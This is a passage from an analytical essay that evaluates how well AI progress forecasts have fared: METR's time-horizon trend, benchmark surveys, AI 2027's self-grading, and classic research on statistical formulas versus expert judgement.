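METR measured 719. The horizon had doubled 3.6 times, while the trend had predicted 1.7 doublings, so the forecast was 1.9 doublings too low. A forecast of no change would have been 3.6 doublings too low, so the trend's skill was about 47%.

The 47% skill figure depends on measuring error in doublings. In minutes, the trend was off by 528 and "no change" by 659, so skill falls to 20%. Squaring the errors in doublings, as the Brier score does with errors in probabilities, raises skill to 72%. Doublings are the natural unit for a quantity that grows by multiplication, but a reader who sees only "47% skill" wouldn't know that the figure depends on a choice about how to measure error.

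The two horizons are also not quite comparable. METR corrected its analysis in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and only the 719-minute figure includes that correction. METR also estimated the 207-day doubling time on its original task suite, whereas both horizons come from the enlarged one. Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both suites in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, and found that one doubling on the original suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the enlarged one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). With that conversion, the 207-day doubling time becomes about 172 days.

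The next table shows how each of these problems could change the result. It also allows for error in the horizon of Opus 4.6, since METR says its error bars are usually about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models.

| Version of the back-test | Predicted horizon | Skill in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 191 minutes | 47% |
| Starting horizon 20% lower | 153 minutes | 43% |
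| Doubling time converted to the new suite | 243 minutes | 56% |
| True horizon of Opus 4.6 half the measured value | 191 minutes | 65% |
| True horizon of Opus 4.6 twice the measured value | 191 minutes | 36% |
| Doubling time of 143 days | 321 minutes | 68% |

In every version, the trend is more accurate than "no change" but still too slow. The last row uses the faster rate that Kwa and colleagues found for models released in 2024. That rate did better than the long-run rate over this particular year, but picking it now requires hindsight. The long-run rate is the more secure of the two, since a faster recent rate can just as easily turn out to be noise.

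One pair of models is weak evidence, because the same trend would have looked excellent if Opus 4.6 had been an unusually weak release. A rough second check also suggests that progress outpaced the trend, though it overlaps with the first. Thomas Kwa wrote in the METR note that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, while a 207-day doubling time would give growth of about two and a half times. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that their mid-January prediction for the year's 50% horizon already looked clearly too low by early March.

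Kwa still thinks the paper did well, because its main claims were the long-run slope and a one-month horizon by about 2030. Nobody can score the 2030 claim yet. At the 207-day pace, a shortfall of 1.9 doublings means being about 13 months late, so the miss so far is modest for a forecast about 2030 but large for anyone who used the trend to plan 2026.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The AI Digest survey also asked for numerical forecasts, and Epoch AI gives enough detail to calculate their skill relative to a forecast of "no change". Cybench tests AI systems on cybersecurity competition problems, OSWorld on simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath on very hard mathematics problems.

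| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
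| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −686% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, and the errors went in both directions. The low figure for SWE-bench Verified partly reflects a late change to the starting value. The survey opened with a best score of 55%, and the organisers added OpenAI o3's score of 71.7% several weeks later. Skill would be 73% if it were measured from 55%.

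The respondents forecast benchmark scores well, but their forecasts of AI's wider effects were much worse. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold by Epoch AI's calculation, which corrects an outdated starting figure. The median forecast of public concern missed the outcome by nearly eight times as much as a forecast of no change would have.

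Others have tested fitted curves in the same way. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) divided past models into four groups by date, then tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it only to the earlier groups. The best method extrapolated a general capability score, computed from several benchmarks, and converted that into a score on the benchmark of interest. For the strongest models of each period, its typical error was about 8 percentage points (a root-mean-square error of 0.082). A similar method based on Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons between models, had a typical error of 9.5 points. Few models are at the frontier in any one period, so these averages are noisy. The skill that an 8-point error represents also depends on how much the benchmark score rose. It is about 80% if the score rose by 40 points and about 20% if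 it rose by 10.

Even a very controlled extrapolation can go wrong if it uses the wrong quantity. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicted a single model's accuracy later in its training. An S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, overshot the later results by about 11 points. The paper therefore extrapolates other measurements that track accuracy, most of them based on whether the correct next word is among the model's top few guesses. The model, test and training method stayed the same here, but forecasts across several years and companies can't hold any of them fixed.

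### How AI 2027 has done

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the group's own dated predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. It gives each quantity a "pace of progress" relative to the scenario, so 0.5 means that the quantity is advancing half as fast as predicted. Overall, the group put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

In AI 2027, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, that step would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, 32 to 49 months after publication. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

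In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

AI 2027's grade for time horizons depends on which version of its forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. But the graph originally published in April 2025 contained an error and showed a faster curve, and the horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve. Readers at the time could reasonably have expected growth to follow the published curve.

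The 1.04 also does little to support the model's superexponential growth. With the model's central inputs and no allowance for AI speeding up research, the time horizon doubles 2.5 times in 346 days on the exponential curve and 2.8 times on the superexponential curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The resulting horizons differ by less than a fifth. METR's error bars are several times wider than that, so one year of data could not have distinguished the two curves, even though they later diverge by years.

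Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research, scored worst and is the hardest to interpret. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial of experienced programmers. Sarma and colleagues recount that the programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The AI 2027 forecasters later lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for its beginning, so uplift had barely grown relative to the original baseline. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the score of only 17% mostly reflected the lower starting estimate, not slow growth. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project suggested that this arguably made the grade too harsh. That is a fair objection if the grade is meant to measure the speed of progress, but it is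 less convincing if the grade is meant to test the forecast, since the starting level was one of the things the forecasters got wrong.

The total also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group chose the first method because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. Still, with the same data, the scenario's takeoff would begin in spring 2028 at 58% and in spring 2027 at 84%.

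By July 2026 the authors had raised their figure to "more like 75%", and the August update from the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may reflect AI progress catching up with the scenario, but the group had also changed its method. It had dropped its older predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses, and had begun to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. Comparing the headline figures therefore can't show how much of the rise is real.

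The August update also lists errors that are hard to express as a pace of progress. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. The authors doubt this happened, because they think they would have heard about it. They call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest predictive error, because the survey they had chosen to measure that attention showed no increase. The scenario predicted a six-month gap between the leading Chinese and American models, which was close to the actual gap of about seven months.

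The authors grade their own forecasts, so they choose the metrics, estimate the values nobody publishes and decide what counts as accurate. They have been open about this, and conceded that one passage they marked as correct was already true when they published it, so a forecast of no change would have earned the same mark. Other forecasters who grade themselves face the same temptation to be generous. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses among ten forecasts for the previous year, and warns readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside reader grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. The reader rates one major prediction wrong, four unsettled and three "on track", a grade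 that is itself a forecast.

A pace can be converted into skill by assuming steady progress. If the scenario predicts ten steps and 6.5 happen, a pace of 65%, the scenario is wrong by 3.5 steps and a forecast of "no change" is wrong by 6.5, so skill is 46%. METR's trend scored almost the same, with the error in the opposite direction. At a pace of 75%, skill would be 67%, and below 50% it would be negative. This calculation treats a very mixed set of predictions as one quantity, but it suggests that a scenario can be much too fast and still beat a forecast of no change.

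It also doesn't score the authors' probabilities, since none of them had 2027 as a median. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028, and he wrote in the August update that 2030 now looks more right. Nobody can confirm that with a Brier score until a superhuman coder exists or the dates have passed. The grades so far also cover the least unusual part of the scenario, the period before AI greatly speeds up AI research.

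### The limits of validation

No forecast of AGI has yet come true, and few have clearly failed, because most of their dates lie in the future. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 will be one of the first to reach its date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it a probability of about 6%, using its author's own definition because Anthropic's was too loose to check. If the prediction fails, the 6% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0036, and a sceptic's forecast of 1% would have a score of 0.0001. The failure would be strong evidence against Anthropic's confidence, but it would hardly help anyone choose between the other two forecasters, who may disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

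Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90% on a given test next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. The AI Digest survey provides some evidence for this worry. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a year of scored benchmark forecasts didn't help settle which group was right about 2030. Epoch AI notes that people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores have to do with AGI.

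Some forecasts may never be scored. AI Digest's question about OpenAI's persuasion rating had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its timelines would assume development as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but a late arrival will no longer count against them if a government or company deliberately slows AI down.

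METR's tasks may also become too short to test a forecast before its target date. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, so if horizons keep doubling every 207 days, they will reach that limit in about three months, by early May 2026. Yet the forecast that matters most to METR concerns a horizon of one working month, roughly ten times the limit. Unless METR can build and time much longer tasks, nobody will be able to continue the back-test on the same scale. Switching to a new suite brings back the problem that Costa found. Costa estimates that METR would need about 31 models measured on both versions to detect even a 10% difference in slope, and there were seven.

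Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem, because they can't show further progress once the best models score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to solve this by combining many benchmarks into a common scale of capability. Models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on that scale, and the paper extrapolates to a score of around 4.4 in October 2028. It warns that progress could slow, that AI could accelerate its own development, and that the trend may already have changed. The forecast gives a number and a date, so someone can score it if new benchmarks keep the scale usable until then.

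Independent checks are scarce too. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks favour newer models, all 52 results share that error, and a forecast that fits them all has passed closer to one test than 52. Costa's sample did not cover all the public evidence, and METR's share might be lower in a wider sample.

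A forecast can help make itself come true. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, so companies knew when they were falling behind. If AI companies treat a doubling time as a target too, a good score will partly reflect how many people believed the forecast.

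### RAND's ratings of signals

In the absence of a track record, Sarma and colleagues rate how robust the available signals are.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power is necessary for capability but does not guarantee it |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Shift of timelines towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
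| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Current methods and benchmarks may not last |
| Specific timeline dates | Low | No track record, and results depend heavily on inputs |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings are for consistency and independence. According to a note to the table, they do not measure predictive accuracy. A "high" means that different sources agree and did not simply copy each other, not that people who followed the signal in the past made better forecasts.

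Even the independence is open to question. Sarma and colleagues themselves observe that the companies investing most are often those predicting AGI soonest, and that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Agreement between methods can be even weaker evidence when the same people supply the inputs. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that extrapolations from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The group acknowledged that its members might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their views, though they had mostly chosen them before looking at the results.

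Forecasters who have already accounted for everything they know shouldn't expect their next revision to go in any particular direction. The Metaculus median moved from 2070 to 2033 in six years, and the most direct conclusion is that the old forecast was much too late. The new one may be better informed, or it may have overshot.

The rating for computing power is the best supported, but Cotra's Biological Anchors model shows that a good forecast of computing power can still lead to a wrong date. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective on the model, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's estimates of spending and of the price of computation were close to what happened, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%.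 Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243. Her figure came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which most of the easy improvements had already been made. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input, and the error in it was large enough to make the model's date wrong.

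## Comparison with expert judgement

Anyone who rejects METR's trend or the AI 2027 model still needs a view of the future, and will usually take it from experts or their own impressions. Rejecting a faulty model therefore helps only if the judgement that replaces it is more accurate. Researchers have compared human judgement with crude formulas for about a century, mostly in psychology, education and politics, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. AI forecasting differs from those fields in important ways, and it has only a short track record.

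### Formulas against experts

One of the earliest comparisons concerned parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected the records of 1,000 men who came before the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess's formula scored each man on 21 factors, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, with one point for each factor in his favour. Two prison psychiatrists also assessed the men. When the formula predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula had to classify everyone.

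In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing how accurately clinicians and statistical rules predict from the same information. According to Aegisdottir (2006), the rule did at least as well in all but one of Meehl's twenty studies. Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 predictions in 2000. By Recht's summary, the rule was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in under 6%.

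Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition under Meehl's rules. Suppose a clinic has many patients with identical records, and 70% of them recover. Anyone who sees only the records gets the best average Brier score, 0.21, by saying 70% for every patient. A clinician who says 60% for some and 80% for others, for reasons unrelated to who recovers, averages 0.22. To beat the formula, the clinician has to notice something that isn't in the records. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things, but he insisted on counting how often they are right when they do.

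Meehl's rules mostly had weights fitted to past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that formulas could beat experts even with crude weights. In one example, the psychology department at the University of Oregon compared its admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. The correlation was only 0.19, though Dawes had comparable committee ratings for just 23 of the 111 students. A regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings for students outside the sample used to fit it. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them gave a correlation of 0.48.

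Dawes and Corrigan also tried random weights. For each problem, they generated 10,000 formulas, fixing only whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| What was to be predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
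| Students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights matched or beat the judges every time, and equal weights always beat them. The reason is that a weighted sum changes little when its weights do. If the variables are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the correlation between one sum with weights a and another with weights b is

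r = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

With two variables and ideal weights of 2 and 1, equal weights give predictions that correlate 0.95 with the ideal predictions. Even reversing the weights to 1 and 2 gives a correlation of 0.80.

Dawes concluded that experts know which variables matter and in which direction, but are bad at combining them. He cited a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated each case's severity. The ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did.

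### Experts against simple extrapolation

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is closer to AI forecasting, because it covers events such as elections, wars and recessions. Over almost twenty years, Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). In a lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock report that, across some 280 experts and 28,000 predictions, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same.

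Formal statistical models outperformed both the simple algorithms and every group of experts. *Book Review Expert Political Judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock's figures, in which the best human forecasters could hardly explain more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the models explained 47% on average. These models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, so they need long and reasonably stable series. Gardner and Tetlock warn that sophisticated algorithms tend to work well until they suddenly fail, and cite the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management as an example.

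Tetlock found that how well experts forecast depended on how they thought, not on their years of experience or specialist knowledge. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea everywhere and were very confident, while "foxes" drew on many sources and often changed their minds. Foxes sometimes beat simple extrapolation by a small margin, and hedgehogs did worse than chance. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

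Later work made expert judgement look better. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that a later forecasting project for the US intelligence community showed that talented forecasters can be found and trained. The best performers in the project's tournaments became known as superforecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions on many subjects. Superforecasters scored 0.096 in 2024, and the median answer of the general public scored 0.121. The average expert's poor showing in 2005 is therefore a weak argument against consulting a well-chosen panel now.

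### Why the results may not transfer to AI

Burgess could check his formula against a thousand men whose outcomes he knew, but AGI has never arrived, so nobody can estimate from past cases how often a given trend leads to it. Recht stresses that Meehl considered only questions with a few possible outcomes, where judges and formulas have the same data and are scored on average over many cases. Using a formula also requires assuming that the future will resemble the past. These conditions hold reasonably well for forecasting next year's time horizon, since METR has already measured many models, but hardly at all for forecasting the year AGI arrives.

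Dawes measured success by correlation, which is also too lenient for timelines. A forecaster who dated every milestone exactly twenty years too late would have a perfect correlation with the real dates. Dawes defended correlation by arguing that most social decisions are comparative. A university with ten places, for example, only needs to rank its applicants to choose the best ten. But a government needs actual dates to know whether it has three years or thirty to prepare.

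Dawes's finding that crude weights work well doesn't carry over, at least to simulation models. Changing a weight in his sums by a factor of two barely changes the predictions, but the dates from the AI 2027 model depend heavily on how much faster each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete is than the last. The success of random weights at predicting student grades therefore doesn't justify a guess at that parameter.

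Dawes anticipated the objection that his outcomes were all short-term. He agreed that the distant future is harder to predict, but saw no reason why formulas should deteriorate faster than people do, and noted that critics had had 25 years to find an example of this. Formulas might deteriorate faster when forecasting AI, because the conditions behind the trend will change if AI begins to do much of the research that improves AI, or if companies can no longer afford to expand their computing power. A person can take such changes into account when an extrapolation can't, but the general evidence gives little reason to expect people to judge the size of the changes well.

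Dawes's advice for small samples is more useful here. He reports that regression weights beat equal weights on new cases only when there are at least 15 or 20 observations per variable. Kwa and colleagues fitted METR's original trend to twelve frontier models, which by that standard is too few even for one variable. The comparison is loose because the rule concerns regression weights, not growth curves, but it favours their simple exponential over a model with many fitted parameters. Dawes's advice also supports letting experts decide which measurements matter and then combining them by a fixed rule.

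### What AI experts have predicted

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed. If people in 1970 and 2010 both say "about twenty years", their answers contain very little information about AI.

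Recent surveys no longer follow this pattern. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060, 38 years away. The median was 24 years away in the 2023 survey and 18 in the 2024 survey. Respondents are reacting to something, but such a rapid shift also means that their earlier answers were poor.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%. Their error was only about 13% smaller than if they had predicted no change. They were closer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects,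 where they predicted 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI, 2025) found a similar bias when it checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Participants had predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading-comprehension test by June 2025. FRI reports that they underestimated progress, superforecasters even more than AI experts. The experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If those are the probabilities of a score at least that high, the results fell at roughly the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of their forecasts. No single result is surprising, and three errors in the same direction suggest a bias but could be chance. The experts were too cautious, but somebody who prepared for the upper quarter of their range would have been ready for all three results, or nearly so.

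Since June 2025, FRI has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey planned to last three years. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the superforecasters qualified through their accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They also wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. This effort makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for any errors.

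AI progress has already overtaken some expert forecasts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median expert forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, but on an earlier set of problems, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the new set would have to be more than twice as hard for the forecast to have been right. FRI itself thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

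The eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, can be compared directly with METR's trend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, one model reached 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts implied further growth of only about 10% and 13%. The next table shows what the trend implies from the same starting point, assuming that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one.

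| Forecast of the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Hours |
|---|---|
| Public median | 3.0 |
| Expert median | 3.4 |
| Superforecaster median | 3.5 |
| Trend from 8 May, doubling every 207 days | 6.9 |
| Trend from 8 May, doubling every 89 days | 19.6 |

Much of this gap comes from timing. Most panellists probably answered before the new result appeared, and anyone extrapolating from an older model would also have started lower. But a fixed rule has the advantage that anybody can reapply it in a minute when a new measurement comes out, while a survey takes weeks. The question may be hard to settle at the end of the year, because the new result is already near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. METR found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the new result corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 12 to 19 hours, and the limit is 16 hours.

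Judgement has not always been too cautious. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median respondent predicted scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath almost exactly and overestimated those on SWE-bench Verified. Full-year results for the 2026 forecasts won't be available until the year ends. The record so far gives no reason to think unaided experts predict AI capabilities better than a simple trend does, and they have probably done worse at predicting the time horizon.

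FRI also asks about AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median without the condition therefore overstates the panel's confidence.

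The panel's low benchmark forecasts don't prove that these dates are too late, since errors over one year may not carry over to AGI.

### Faults in surveys

titotal and others criticised the AI 2027 model partly because small choices inside it had large effects. Surveys have the same problem, but their choices are less visible. In LEAP's first round, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. It then reported the answers as though they were the probabilities of each scenario.

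The share of a panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert is sure that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and expects 60% of the panel to call it moderate and 40% rapid. They would answer 40% for rapid even if they saw almost no chance that a majority would choose it. Another expert who sees a 40% chance of progress so fast that everybody will call it rapid could give the same answer, despite having a very different view of the risk. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), FRI revised its report after a critic pointed this out and titotal explained the error in detail. Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which could lead respondents to treat very fast progress as the normal case.

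Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had a different complaint about the fifth round, in which FRI asked when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that FRI's blog summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, but readers who see only a headline median do miss the forecasters' reasons and the range of their opinions.

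Medians can also jump between rounds. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Metaculus's median for AGI moved by about 37 years between 2020 and early 2026. Correcting a tenfold error in all of METR's horizons would move an extrapolated date by only about two years. Someone who rejects the extrapolation because its measurements are unreliable, and uses a survey median instead, may well be choosing the less stable number.

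Some of this movement is reasonable, since researchers learned a great deal about language models in those years. But a median can also change because different people answered. AI Impacts uses answers from whoever replies out of a large list of researchers, and Metaculus uses forecasts from whoever chooses to take part. LEAP surveys a standing panel, which reduces this problem but doesn't make the panel representative. Its public group consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, and FRI reweights their answers to match the US population. Reweighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for an unusual interest in forecasting.

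Experts would still disagree about timelines if surveys had better wording and sampling. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A median hides this disagreement. If half of a panel expects AGI around 2030 and the other half around 2070, the median may fall near 2050, which nobody on the panel expects.

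### Combining models with judgement

A forecaster can avoid choosing between a model and a panel by averaging them. The benefit depends on how their errors differ. If one forecast is off by e₁ and the other by e₂, the squared error of their average is

((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − ((e₁ − e₂)/2)²

The first term on the right is the average of the two squared errors. The second is the reduction in squared error that comes from the disagreement between the forecasts. If a trend is two doublings too low and a panel is one doubling too high, their average is half a doubling too low, which is better than either. If the panel is instead one doubling too low, the average is one and a half doublings too low, which is worse than the panel alone. The average is never less accurate than the worse forecast, but it is more accurate than both only when their errors differ enough.

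For a quantity that grows by doubling, it makes sense to average the logarithms. Combining the experts' 3.4 hours and the slower trend's 6.9 hours this way gives 4.8 hours for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence in *AIA Forecaster* that a weaker forecast can improve a stronger one. At the investment firm Bridgewater, they built a forecasting system from language models and tested it on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market's probabilities, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone because the system made partly different mistakes. In general, if two forecasts are unbiased and one typically errs by twice as much as the other, the best weighted average still gives the worse one positive weight as long as the correlation between their errors is below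 0.5.

Expert forecasts of AI progress may be highly correlated with forecasts that extend METR's time-horizon trend. LEAP's panellists forecast METR's time horizon directly, and many people who answer questions about AGI will have seen METR's chart. Averaging such a panel with METR's trend partly counts the same evidence twice. A forecast based on something else, such as economists' experience of how slowly firms adopt new technology, would add more to the average even if it were less accurate on its own.

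Instead of averaging, a forecaster can start from the model's output and adjust it for whatever the model leaves out. Lifland did this when he set his own median for a superhuman coder later than his model's. Meehl's broken-leg example supports such adjustments. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema, but someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should override it. Similarly, if a government stopped all large training runs tomorrow, forecasters should no longer apply a 207-day doubling time to next year's models.

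People tend to see too many "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding a formula. In a 1966 review by Jack Sawyer, clinicians who had interviewed the people they were assessing did no better than formulas that lacked the interview information. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever been shown to do better. Staff could easily spot the formula's mistakes but had no similar list of their own mistakes. Critics of AI forecasts are in much the same position, because they can inspect a published model's code but can't inspect a private hunch in the same way.

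Alur and colleagues found that the reason for an adjustment matters. They first had a language model read several forecasts of the same event, weigh them and give its own estimate. Its estimates were substantially less accurate than the average of the forecasts, because it gave too much weight to outliers. The model did better when they had it identify where the forecasts disagreed and search for facts that might settle the disagreement. Human forecasters may not behave like language models, but the result fits Meehl's example, in which the clinician is right to override the record because of a new fact rather than a different feeling about the old ones.

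The researchers also corrected a consistent bias. Language models give probabilities too close to 50%, and may give 60% when the evidence justifies 85%, so the system moves its probabilities away from 50% by a fixed formula. This works because the researchers have many scored forecasts from which to estimate the bias. There is too little evidence to correct AI experts' forecasts in the same way by raising them all, and in 2025 doing so would have made the AI Digest forecast for SWE-bench Verified worse.

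A simulation such as AI 2027's combines modelling with expert judgement, since most of its inputs are judgements by the people who built it. Dawes studied a simpler version, which he called bootstrapping, where he fitted a formula to an expert's past judgements and then used it in the expert's place. The formula usually did better than the expert because it applied the same weights every time. Random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, so the gain came from consistency rather than from any special insight in the expert's weights. A simulation also applies its builders' assumptions consistently, but if they are wrong about how fast the doublings speed up, its forecasts will consistently reflect that mistake.

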